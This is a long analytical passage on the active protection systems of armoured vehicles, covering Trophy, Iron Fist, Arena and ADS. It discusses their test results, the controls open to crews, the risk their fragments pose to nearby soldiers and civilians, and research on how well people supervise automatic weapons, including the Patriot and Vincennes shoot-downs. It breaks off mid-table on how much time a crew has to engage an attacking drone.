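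- Iron Fist, on the Bradley, was inconsistent. Interceptors that failed to go off and power failures in the launcher caused many of its misses.

Trophy's result needs qualifying because most of the shots were at a bare hull and turret that did not power the system, with plain steel plates in place of the tank's real armour. The Army knew so little about the Israeli system that it relied heavily on contractors to set it up. Defense Daily's *Army's vehicle missile shields hold pending better testing* quotes an earlier DOT&E report, according to which Trophy countered two of three classes of threat. That report called it reasonable to assume that results from this phase were "optimistic", partly because contractors had imposed corrections and limits during the tests.

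An Army spokeswoman, Ashley Givens, replied that Trophy had performed as anticipated and that the tank "was protected from all the incoming threats". The Rafael official told Breaking Defense that American testers had fired at a Trophy-equipped tank 48 times without a kill. Neither statement necessarily contradicts DOT&E, because armour can save a tank after an interception fails. Forty-eight shots are also a small sample for estimating survival. If the chance of losing the tank were 6 per cent per shot, 48 shots without a loss would still happen about one time in 20.

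The next round of Trophy tests, which ended in September 2019, was more demanding. DOT&E lists 62 live-fire tests, some with clutter, rain or concrete walls. A platoon also spent about two weeks on manoeuvres and gunnery with Trophy on its tanks. Testers then fired four inert RPGs to see whether the system had kept its calibration. The Army meanwhile tried two replacements for Iron Curtain on the Stryker: a lighter Trophy and a version of ADS, the German design with the half-millisecond reaction time. It chose neither, because of their performance and immaturity.

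In 2022 the Army fired 39 more shots at a newer Abrams with Trophy. Some of these tests added gunfire, nearby vehicles or a turning turret. Trophy again intercepted most of the threats, and DOT&E found the same strengths and deficiencies as on the older tank. DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)* later called the system effective "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles", but did not name the exceptions.

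Iron Fist improved after a substantial redesign. Dunn (2023), in *Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems*, reported for the Army that tests completed in October 2022 had shown "significantly improved results". DOT&E agreed that the system was better but still found deficiencies in its effectiveness. It declined to assess how the finished product would perform because the contractor had changed the software and calibration so often during the tests. Effectiveness matters more on the Bradley than on the Abrams, because the Bradley's thinner armour can absorb less of what remains after an interception.

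The Army planned to repeat the Iron Fist tests before a trial with soldiers in fiscal year 2025. It has since awarded Elbit, the manufacturer, a $228 million contract to supply the system for the Bradley, according to *U.S. Army Awards Elbit Systems $228M Bradley Vehicle Protection Contract* (2026). But neither DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* nor its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has a chapter on the Bradley, the Abrams or active protection, so they do not show whether the Army repeated the tests or what the results were.

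DOT&E keeps the details of Trophy's performance in two classified reports, from June 2020 and March 2023. Its public summaries give no interception percentages, so "most" could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent. In 2020 DOT&E also complained that the first test plan for the newer Abrams left out relevant threats that intelligence agencies had identified, and the later summaries do not list the weapons that the testers fired.

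The summaries also give no rate of false firings, and live-fire tests on this scale could hardly establish one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fires at fewer than one harmless object in 100,000, testers would have to expose it to about 300,000 harmless objects without a false firing. Two weeks of manoeuvres and gunnery might supply a useful number of bullets and passing vehicles, but DOT&E has not published how many objects the radars tracked there or how many times, if any, the systems fired by mistake.

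## What the crew can set, and when they switch the system off

Engineers set the conditions under which an active protection system fires, and the crew decide when those conditions apply. Operators of Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends warships, can also adjust the range of speeds at which it treats an object as a target, as Boulanin and Verbruggen explain. No such adjustment appears in the published descriptions of Arena and Trophy. A vehicle's crew choose between broadly four operating states, though their names vary and some systems may lack one or more of them.

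| State | Does it detect threats? | May it fire? | What the crew give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | No | Protection and warning |
| Standby | Yes | No | Protection |
| Armed in some sectors | Yes | Only at threats from the armed sectors | Protection on the other sides |
| Armed | Yes | At any threat within its coverage | Some safety for people near the vehicle |

Trophy may soon also have a "silent mode". Petrov reports in *Future Armoured Vehicles Central and Eastern Europe* that EuroTrophy is offering this setting, which uses a sensor called Othello so that the radars can be switched off, hiding the vehicle from an enemy listening for their signals.

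An armed system may also have no interceptors left. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's tank shield shot down seven drones* (2026), Arena-M, the current version of Russia's Arena, stopped seven drones that attacked one tank in Ukraine and then ran out of interceptors, and the Ukrainians destroyed the tank. A commander therefore needs to know how many interceptors are left as well as which state the system is in.

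### Who sets the state, and what the crew see

Arena's export version gives the commander the simplest choice. According to a Russian arms catalogue's entry, *Arena-E Active Protection System*, the commander switches the system on at a control panel and it then works automatically. The manufacturer presents this as an advantage because it lets the crew concentrate on fighting. The entry mentions no way to arm one side only. Arena covers an arc of 220 to 270 degrees that turns with the turret. When the gunner turns the turret towards a target, the area Arena can fire into moves too, and may then include soldiers who had been safe outside it.

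The commander can also fire Arena's munitions by hand in an emergency, but cannot use this control to stop an automatic launch. Firing by hand would not help against an RPG, because Arena detects targets at 50 metres and an RPG covers that distance in 0.17 seconds.

Trophy offers finer control, according to the companies that sell it. The War Zone's *Images Emerge Of M1A2 Abrams Tank Equipped With Trophy Active Protection System* draws on a brochure from Leonardo, one of Trophy's main contractors, and gives the example of infantry walking along the left side of a tank. Trophy can then be switched off on that side, or set only to detect threats there, while the other sides stay armed. Leonardo DRS's sales page, *Trophy Active Protection System*, also lists "user-defined protection zones". The "user" could be the commander in the turret or a technician who programs the zones before the mission.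 If it is the technician, the setting will be wrong as soon as the infantry cross to the other side of the tank. The Pentagon test office's public summaries report no test of the sector controls.

Soft kill can leave the crew more choice, because smoke released by mistake seldom injures anyone. Galix, which the French army mounted on its Leclerc tanks in the late 1990s, could fire smoke and decoys automatically, according to Feickert. It could also fire anti-personnel rounds automatically, so a launcher built mainly for smoke can still injure people.

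The American Bradley has a laser-warning kit that leaves the response to the crew. According to DVIDS, the US military's news service, the kit sounds an alarm and shows where the laser is coming from, so the commander can turn a viewer in that direction. The joint American and Canadian concept of 2006 would have let the commander choose the response only against distant missiles.

Trophy's display shows where a shot came from, but published descriptions don't mention it showing people in the path of the fragments. The crew have to look for those people themselves, which is hard from inside a closed vehicle. Trevithick (2023), in *Merkava Tank's Trophy Protection System Showcased In Hamas Video*, describes an ambush in Khan Younis in which a Merkava was driving fast down a street with its hatches shut, and notes that both speed and closed hatches can limit what a crew notices.

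Crews may seldom change the state. At a meeting of experts held by the International Committee of the Red Cross in March 2016, a participant asked whether Trophy was always in its automatic mode. According to the meeting's report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a speaker replied that crews normally activated it for a whole operation, such as a vehicle's journey. In that case the commander decides once for the whole route, including streets that nobody in the vehicle has seen yet.

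### Four powers that people call control

People who say that a crew controls its active protection system may mean any of four powers:

- Authorising a class of engagements means allowing the system in advance to fire at, say, any rocket that comes from the front during the next hour.
- Approving an engagement means agreeing to one particular shot before the system fires it.
- Cancelling an engagement means stopping one particular shot after the system has selected its target.
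- Shutting down means ending the system's permission to fire before the next threat arrives.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe five levels of human control, adapted from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the third level, a human in the loop approves an attack, and at the fourth, a human on the loop can abort one. The crew of a vehicle system with an off switch cannot abort an attack in progress, so the system seems to fit the fourth level only in part.

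According to the ICRC (2019), a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so. The crew of an armoured vehicle have the mechanism, since they can switch the system off, but during an interception they lack the time and usually the awareness.

Operators of air-defence systems can have all four powers because their targets are usually farther away. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe one mode with a human in the loop and another with a human on the loop. The British Rapier takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, which gives an attentive operator a chance to intervene.

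| Power | Air-defence system | Armed hard-kill system on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise a class of engagements | Yes | Yes, by arming all or some sectors |
| Approve one engagement | Yes, in one mode | No |
| Cancel one engagement | Yes, if there is time | No |
| Shut down before the next one | Yes | Yes, unless the next threat follows at once |

Even in air defence, a commander may not have time to cancel an attack. Another speaker at the 2016 meeting said that the commander of C-RAM, a gun that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, could deactivate it to stop an attack at any time. When asked whether the weapon's speed left time for human intervention, a speaker answered that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. That answer gives good reason to think that commanders authorise its use carefully, but it does not show that they could stop a shot.

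According to its catalogue entry, Arena-E is ready for another attack 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the last one, so if something harmless sets it off twice in a second, the commander has no time to switch it off between the two shots. Switching a system off helps when minutes pass between firings and the crew know what happened, as when an Israeli brigade stopped its activity after Trophy's false firing in 2013.

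In practice, the crew controls the system mostly by authorising it to fire. They can limit that authorisation to part of a journey by arming the system only then, and to certain directions if the system has sectors. None of the published controls lets them authorise firing only when nobody is in the path of the fragments.

### What American sergeants asked for

The US Army let soldiers try Iron Fist on the Bradley in September 2022, at its Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. DOT&E published two suggestions from the senior sergeants who took part. They wanted the Bradley's commander to be able to select protected zones and put them in standby while soldiers got in and out. They also wanted the system to alert the crew to near misses, so that the crew could fire at the attacker.

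The request for standby makes particular sense for the Bradley, which, unlike the Abrams, carries infantry as well as its crew. The infantry leave through the rear and may have to do so under fire. Iron Fist defends the vehicle with explosive projectiles, as DOT&E noted in an earlier report. If the commander had only one switch for the whole system, he or she would have to either endanger these soldiers or leave the front and sides unprotected as well as the rear. The request suggests that the version the sergeants tried had no convenient way to put single zones in standby, though DOT&E does not describe its controls.

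Israel National News reported that Trophy alerted soldiers in March 2011 to a missile it did not intercept. Because a rocket that narrowly misses is a clear sign that the street is under attack, a commander who had put the rear zone in standby might respond to such an alert by arming it again or calling the soldiers back inside.

DOT&E recommended that the Army consider adding the sergeants' suggestions to the production version. It observed the trial but did not use the results to assess Iron Fist, and it did not publish how many sergeants took part. At the time, the Army planned to equip one brigade, with 138 Bradleys. DOT&E's latest annual report does not show whether the Army made the changes.

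### The danger to people outside

A hard-kill system intercepts the incoming weapon close to the vehicle, where infantry often walk. The interceptor's blast and fragments can injure them, as can pieces of the broken weapon, or its warhead if it explodes in the air. Pieces of a rocket keep much of its speed and continue roughly towards the vehicle. DOT&E expects the armour of an Abrams to absorb them, but they can still injure a soldier standing beside the tank.

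The published figures on this danger are few and hard to compare:

| System | Published claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-E | Danger zone for infantry with a radius of 20 to 30 m | Russian arms catalogue |
| Hard-kill systems and reactive armour in general | Charges that could kill at 30 to 40 feet (9 to 12 m) | The War Zone, without test data |
| Trophy | Risk below 1 per cent for people nearby | Rafael |
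| ADS | Blast directed almost straight down | Rheinmetall |

Arena's danger zone is 40 to 60 metres across, though the manufacturer calls it "small". That is wider than most streets, so soldiers on either pavement would be inside it. The manufacturer also promises a level of safety "excluding any accidental functioning", which no maker of a system that relies on radar can guarantee.

Rafael's figure of less than 1 per cent applies even if the rocket's warhead explodes, according to Breaking Defense. The Singapore Ministry of Defence repeats the figure but attributes it to Rafael, so this is not independent confirmation. Neither source says how close "nearby" is, or whether the risk applies to each person or each interception. If each of six soldiers had a 1 per cent chance of injury, an interception would have almost a 6 per cent chance of hurting at least one of them.

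Rafael's official also told Breaking Defense that Trophy had intercepted missiles while commanders had their heads out of the hatch, and once while a commander was climbing out, without injuring any of them. This is reassuring for the crew, but it is weak evidence about the risk to a soldier standing in the line of fire, because the commanders were on top of the tank and Trophy fires outwards.

There is also little evidence about harm to civilians. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said there had been no reports of civilian casualties from Trophy. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Trophy reportedly caused none in Gaza in 2014, but they cite the ICRC's report of the same meeting, so their statement is not independent evidence. It would also be hard in a battle to tell whether an interceptor, a missile or a shell had caused a wound.

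To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk of injury per interception is below 1 per cent, Rafael would need about 300 interceptions with people nearby and no injuries. Trophy may well have made 300 interceptions since October 2023, given the Israeli military's estimate of thousands, but that estimate does not include how many people were nearby or injured.

Rheinmetall advertises the safety of ADS, the German system with charges around the vehicle. The War Zone (2018) reports that its small charges direct their blast almost straight down, away from people near the vehicle. But customers can add charges to protect the roof, and it is unclear how safe an upward blast would be. In January 2018 an outside auditor found that the system met IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety. The standard covers whether equipment works as intended and fails safely, but not how far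 fragments fly.

The engineers also tried to cause false alarms in ADS with water, dead leaves and smoke grenades. They then left one of its radars outdoors on a building for three years, and it never registered a bird or anything else as a threat. However, a radar that averaged one error a year would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of going three years without one. At that rate, 200 vehicles would have 200 radar errors a year, even with only one radar per vehicle. A radar error would not necessarily fire a charge, because ADS also uses optical sensors, but a radar on a moving vehicle meets far more clutter than one on a building.

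### The case for and against switching off

Feickert describes a dilemma for the US military. If engineers can reduce the danger to people outside the vehicle but not remove it, commanders may have to switch the system off near infantry or civilians. They would then lose its protection in towns, where attackers can hide close to the road. An enemy who knew about the restriction could exploit it.

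Switching the system off protects people beside the vehicle from the interceptor, but it leaves them and the crew exposed to the missile. The missile may well do more damage, as US Army officials told Feickert, but this does not help a commander who does not know whether anyone is waiting in the street to fire one.

Israeli crews seem to accept the risk more often than not. According to the speaker at the ICRC's meeting, they normally leave Trophy on for a whole operation. Gunnery Sergeant Christopher Boyette, a tank adviser writing in the Marine Corps Gazette (2018), reports that the Israelis did not have to change how their tanks and infantry work together, although he thinks the US Marines might. Rafael's official said that Israeli procedures keep infantry well away from armoured vehicles to avoid running them over, but that soldiers in combat often shelter behind a tank anyway. Trevithick,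 however, writes that Trophy may not always be active, especially when infantry are nearby. Rafael's brochure, which he quotes, mentions a "pre-defined safety zone for friendly troops", but such a zone is useful only if the troops know where it is and can stay in it during a fight.

### Infantry leaving a vehicle in a street

Suppose an infantry fighting vehicle stops in a street where attackers may be waiting with RPGs. Six soldiers leave through the rear and stay within reach of the interceptor's fragments for 30 seconds. The following numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration:

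- An RPG that hits the vehicle kills or badly wounds two people on average, counting those inside and outside.
- The armed system stops 80 per cent of RPGs.
- Whenever the system fires towards the soldiers, each of them has a 5 per cent chance of death or serious injury, whether or not it stops the rocket.

If an RPG comes from the rear and the system is armed, the interceptor causes 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 casualties on average. Rockets that get through add 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, for a total of 0.7. With the system off, the average is 2. Arming it is clearly better in this case, even though it puts the soldiers in danger from their own vehicle.

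In general, switching off is better during an attack only if

n × r > s × H

Here n is the number of people within reach of the fragments, r is the risk to each of them when the system fires, s is the share of rockets the system stops, and H is the number of casualties from a hit. With the numbers above, r would have to exceed 27 per cent. Rafael's figure is far below that, but a soldier a few metres from one of Arena's munitions might face a higher risk.

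Bystanders can reverse the result. Suppose 20 civilians are standing 15 metres away, where a hit on the vehicle would hardly affect them but the interceptor's fragments could. With 26 people in danger, switching the system off is better once r exceeds about 6 per cent. The calculation gives a wounded civilian the same weight as a wounded crew member, but an army may reasonably give civilians more, since they did not choose to be there and the law protects them.

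The chance of an attack also matters, because an armed system may fire by mistake. A false firing towards the soldiers would cause 0.3 casualties on average, while arming the system reduces casualties by 1.3 for each real attack from the rear. Switching it off is therefore better if such an attack is less than about a quarter as likely as a false firing. Attacks would normally be that unlikely at a base, but rarely in a street where fighters have been seen that morning.

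The sergeants' standby zones add a third option. Suppose one attack in four comes from the rear, and the system fires towards the soldiers only in those attacks. The table shows the average number of casualties per attack.

| Risk to each soldier when the system fires to the rear | Fully armed | Rear in standby | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.42 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| 5 per cent | 0.48 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
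| 40 per cent | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

Putting the rear zone on standby is the best choice only if the interceptor is very dangerous to the soldiers. In all three cases, however, it is much better than switching the whole system off, because the system is still armed against three-quarters of the attacks. A commander who is unwilling to fire over the soldiers' heads therefore gains a great deal from being able to set each sector separately.

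To choose well, the commander would need to know several things before the soldiers get out:

- how likely an attack is in this street, and from which direction
- where the soldiers will go, and whether any civilians are nearby
- how dangerous the interceptor is at those distances
- how often the system fires by mistake
- which launchers still have rounds

Scouts and the crew's own observation can supply some of this information. The danger from the interceptor and the rate of false firings have to come from tests, and the army has to turn the results into a simple rule beforehand, because nobody will work this out while soldiers are about to leave the vehicle.

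The commander also has to remember to arm the zone again. Soldiers moving at 2 metres per second need 15 seconds to get 30 metres away, the outer limit of Arena's danger zone. A busy commander who leaves the zone in standby for five minutes instead of 30 seconds exposes the vehicle for ten times as long. A timer or audible reminder could help, but a timer that armed the zone automatically might do so while a wounded soldier was still lying behind the vehicle.

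If every vehicle disarms its rear zone when the ramp drops, RPG teams can learn the routine and fire at the rear when they see the ramp drop. This makes an attack more likely during those 30 seconds than at other times, which strengthens the case for staying armed. The army could vary the routine, or send the soldiers out behind a wall or under smoke.

Crews could work out such rules in exercises, but the US Army's exercise with Trophy in late 2018 was poorly suited to this. An armoured platoon manoeuvred against an opposing force, but the exercise did not simulate the casualties that Trophy would have prevented or caused. DOT&E reported that this hindered the platoon in developing tactics for the system. The Army was then developing simulators and other training aids for Trophy but had no plans for real-time casualty assessment.

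## How well people supervise weapons that fire automatically

Once a commander has armed an active protection system, somebody has to notice when it should no longer be armed. Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision since the 1940s and have found that people are poor at it. They trust the machine too much, stop paying attention, or lose the skills they would need without it. After too many false alarms, they may trust it too little and switch it off. The experiments described here tested cadets, drivers and radar operators, so they apply to tank crews only by analogy.

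### Too much trust, and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People show it when they follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) measured how often people follow wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young civilians surveyed in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, labelled as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

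In the easier rounds, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, the cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following it and the civilians about 18 per cent, according to the paper's statistical model. The difference may come from military training or from the kind of person who enters West Point, and the comparison cannot show which.

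The experiment did not measure failures to act, which matter more on a vehicle. An armed system gives its commander no advice to accept or reject. The more likely mistake is leaving it armed while soldiers climb out, because nothing on the display prompts anyone to disarm it.

Soldiers can also trust a machine too little. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a system that recommends targets for military strikes. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if the collateral damage would be high. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no automation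 bias. But people who prefer a human source may still fail to notice when a machine is wrong, which is what the West Point experiment tested.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both their groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Judging by the number of trials it covers, this figure appears to include trials in which people kept a first answer that was already right, so it probably overstates distrust.

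### Long, uneventful watches

People who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in the laboratory in 1948, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since. The people Mackworth tested did clearly worse after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that telling a vehicle's crew to stay alert would not help. In a later experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes also helped markedly.

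Nearly all the evidence that vigilance declines over time comes from laboratories. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of this decline, only four of them done during real work. Two of the four involved radar operators. In one, operators' performance declined after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. The other mixed simulated data into live air traffic for 16 operators and found no decline. The effect is well established in experiments, but its size in a working control room is uncertain.

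Automated cars are a closer comparison, because the driver has to supervise a machine that nearly always works. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people watched the road from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes, and they noticed fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) reports a steeper decline in people supervising an automated car than in people driving themselves.

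Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers adapt over days in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. Forty-five people each completed five 25-minute city drives in a simulator. The car steered and braked automatically, and an eye-tracking system warned drivers who looked away for too long. Near the end of the last drive, the car did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and gave no warning, when it was 5.79 seconds from a collision.

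For 22 of the drivers, the car had worked perfectly until then. Nineteen of them (86 per cent) intervened only after passing the sign, and two crashed. For the other 23, the car had issued several warnings on each drive that it had reached its limits and that they must take over. Fifteen of them (65 per cent) intervened only after the sign, and one crashed. With groups this small, the difference between 86 and 65 per cent could be due to chance, but the second group's reaction times were also significantly shorter. Drivers who had seen the car reach its limits seem to have watched it more carefully.

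The drivers had nearly six seconds, far more than a vehicle crew has during an interception. An inattentive crew can miss changes around the vehicle, such as infantry returning to it from a side street.

A crew on a quiet border may miss this because they are bored, and a crew in battle may miss it because they are busy with something else. Tired people do not always rely more on automation. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, found that people supervising several surveillance drones in a long, dull task relied on the automation less as time went on.

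### Skills that fade

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's air-defence systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) warns that operators who only watch a machine gradually lose the ability to do its work themselves. This is a known problem among airline pilots who depend heavily on automatic flight controls. His warning is based on experience, not a controlled experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the research on attention.

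Tank crews with an automatic defence could lose older skills, such as spotting missile teams, keeping behind cover and moving before an enemy can aim. They cannot lose the skill of shooting down rockets, because they never had it. Major Sapir, the Israeli tank commander whose head was beside the launcher when Trophy fired in 2014, told Ziesing that with Trophy "you don't have to worry" about anti-tank weapons. If crews believe him, they will practise the older skills less and miss them most when the system is in standby or out of rounds.

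### False alarms and the off switch

Three fishermen drowned off Scotland in April 2016 when their trawler flooded. The boat had flood alarms, but the crew had switched them off because false alarms kept waking them, according to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*. Hospitals have the same problem. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80 to 99 per cent of alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff silencing, disabling or ignoring them.

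Experiments give mixed results on how many false alarms people will tolerate. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants searched road scenes for hazards with the help of warning sounds. Once the researchers added false alarms, participants ignored the warnings, even in the more reliable condition. Some earlier studies found that people comply more with a more reliable system, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

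A vehicle crew would rarely see enough false firings to get used to them. In the earlier illustration of tanks on a quiet border, even the loose threshold caused only one false firing per tank every 100 days. But a false firing throws fragments, so a single one can halt a whole brigade, as one by Trophy did in 2013. The US military reacted more drastically in 2003 to errors by Patriot, an air-defence missile system.

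### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot's operators have powers that tank crews lack. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks, so when it entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use that mode. Crews needed it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for step-by-step approval. Hawley writes that the Army came out of that war overconfident in the system. It then shortened operators' training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

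During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot shot down a British Tornado jet that it had classified as a radar-homing missile. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, according to *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

Commanders now wanted a second check before each shot, so they left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers in standby. Then electromagnetic interference made a radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, a battalion-level officer, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for the missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead.

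An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor. Hawley considers this unfair, because in both incidents the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, which was to trust the system and carry out drills by rote. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require. Hawley has an interest in showing that his 1992 warning was right, but the Army board also criticised the rote drills.

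After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shoot-downs. That comparison is hard to justify, since no more ballistic missiles came and no one has identified any deaths caused by the restriction. Hawley attributes this to luck. If missiles had come, getting permission to fire would often have taken too long.

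The Army later added incidents like these to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classification of a track. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made the same kind of error in tests when events did not follow the script.

### The Vincennes

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and took the aircraft for a threat.

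Puscas gives a different account, in which a badly designed display led the controllers to think the airliner was descending towards the ship, and they trusted Aegis too much to challenge its identification. The display problem is consistent with the system's data being right, since people can misread correct data on a bad screen. But her claim about trust is not, because a crew that overrides a correct identification has trusted the system too little.

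The crew had minutes to decide and full authority over the shot, so a human decision is not necessarily safer than an automatic one. If an army could somehow give a tank commander time to approve each interception, a frightened commander could also refuse a correct one.

### From the missile battery to the tank

The mistake that destroyed the F-18 could happen in almost the same way on an armoured vehicle. Suppose a commander puts the rear zone in standby, as the sergeants who tried Iron Fist wanted to do, then rearms it while soldiers are still close to the vehicle. The commander expects only to be ready for the next threat, but if the radar is already holding a false track in that zone, the system may fire at once. The public descriptions of Trophy and Iron Fist do not cover this case. Armies should test it, and crews should know the result before they use the standby control.

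Training crews to question the computer's classification may help a Patriot operator who has ten seconds, but a tank commander cannot use that skill during an interception. A higher headquarters also cannot keep the authority to approve each shot at an RPG, because waiting for its permission would amount to switching the system off.

Patriot and the Vincennes hit aircraft with people in them, and the deadly error was misidentifying the target. An APS can endanger people nearby even when it identifies the rocket correctly, so the commander has more reason than a Patriot operator to watch the street rather than the radar picture.

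### What a crew has to understand

Trophy's first interception in 2011 bewildered the Israeli crew even though they had been watching the right place. According to the Rafael executive who described their radio traffic to JNS, they were on lookout at the Gaza border and had reported a figure moving around a building on the other side. The sighting could have helped them only before the interception, as a reason to have the system armed.

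Sapir admitted that he did not know exactly how Trophy works, but this is less worrying than it sounds because he could arm it sensibly without knowing how its radar measures speed. He would need to know what it fires at, where the fragments go, what each control changes, and that it does not check for people in the way.

Puscas describes a standard account of such knowledge, which the engineer Mica Endsley calls situation awareness. Its three levels are perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A commander might perceive that the rear zone is armed and the ramp is down. To understand the situation, the commander must connect these facts and realise that the soldiers are standing where the system may fire. Projection is the hardest, especially for a commander who arms the system for a whole journey at once.

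Experience alone will not teach a crew how far to trust the system. Sapir told Ziesing that every time Hamas fired on a tank with Trophy, the attack failed. The Israeli military estimates that the system's success rate in the recent war was 85 per cent. At that rate, a crew attacked five times would still see five interceptions 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵), and could easily conclude that the system never fails. Crews need the army's test results and combat records, including the false firings, but armies keep most of those secret.

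*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of automated systems. For an active protection system, an examiner could ask crews whether it would fire at a rocket that is going to miss the tank but hit the infantry beside it, and what it would do if the launcher on that side were empty. Crews who can answer such questions know enough to arm the system, even if they cannot explain how the radar works.

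### What better displays and training can do

When Puscas wrote her 2022 study, diplomats at the United Nations were discussing displays and controls as a way to keep weapons under human control. She drew on interviews with specialists in how people work with machines, and on experience with automated cars. She reports that designers can keep operators involved by giving them objects to search for or prompting them to check the system's status. But many of the specialists doubted that a simple display makes a complicated system manageable, since it may only hide the complexity. One told her that it is hard to make sense of a sudden event after a long quiet period "no matter how good the interface is".

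Experiments published since then are more encouraging. In the Israeli study of targeting decisions, people given more detailed information trusted the machine and human officers equally. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. How far the adviser had been tested made little difference to the civilians. The drivers whose car had signalled its limits reacted faster when it failed without warning. These results suggest that people supervise a machine better if they know its record and have seen it reach its limits.

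An army could apply this cheaply by training crews on a simulator where the defence misses some rockets, sometimes fires at nothing, and runs out of rounds. Hawley cautions that it is hard to simulate the extreme situations in which judgement matters most, and that routine practice does not always build the skills for them. Simulator training would still correct the belief that the system cannot fail.

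The vehicle's display could show the armed zones, the rounds left on each side and, if soldiers carried position trackers, where they are. It could also explain each shot afterwards. For an APS, such explanations are more useful than a live display of what the system is doing, because nobody can follow a process that lasts 0.3 seconds, though Puscas thinks live displays are arguably more useful in military operations in general. A short report of what the radar had tracked, and for how long, could help the crew recognise a false firing and decide whether to leave the system armed.

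Some of the conditions for effective supervision have to be settled before the army buys the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. If the manufacturer provided only one switch for the whole vehicle, training cannot enable the commander to arm just one side.

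These improvements don't let anyone stop a shot under way, and each new message competes for attention with the radio, the gunner and the view from the hatch. A prompt to check the rear zone is useful when soldiers are about to get out. If it also sounds every time someone opens a hatch to look around, the crew will soon treat it as the fishermen treated their flood alarm.

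## Drones and return fire, where a person may have time to decide

An RPG covers 100 metres in a third of a second. A small attack drone may take more than three seconds, so a crew that cannot approve a shot at a rocket might still be able to approve one at a drone. The drones that threaten tanks most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using live video from an onboard camera. A crew may also have time after an interception to decide whether to fire back at the attacker.

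### The time budget for a drone

Elbit says its Iron Fist system can detect a drone at about 1.5 kilometres, according to The War Zone's *Tank Active Protection Systems Could Be Used To Shoot Down Drones*. FPV drones vary in speed, so the table uses two assumed speeds: 30 metres per second (108 km/h) for an ordinary approach and 50 for a fast dive. As in the earlier examples, the machine needs 0.30 seconds and intercepts the drone 10 metres from the vehicle.

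| Detection distance | Left for a person at 30 m/s | Left for a person at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m (Elbit's figure for Iron Fist) | 49 s | 30 s |
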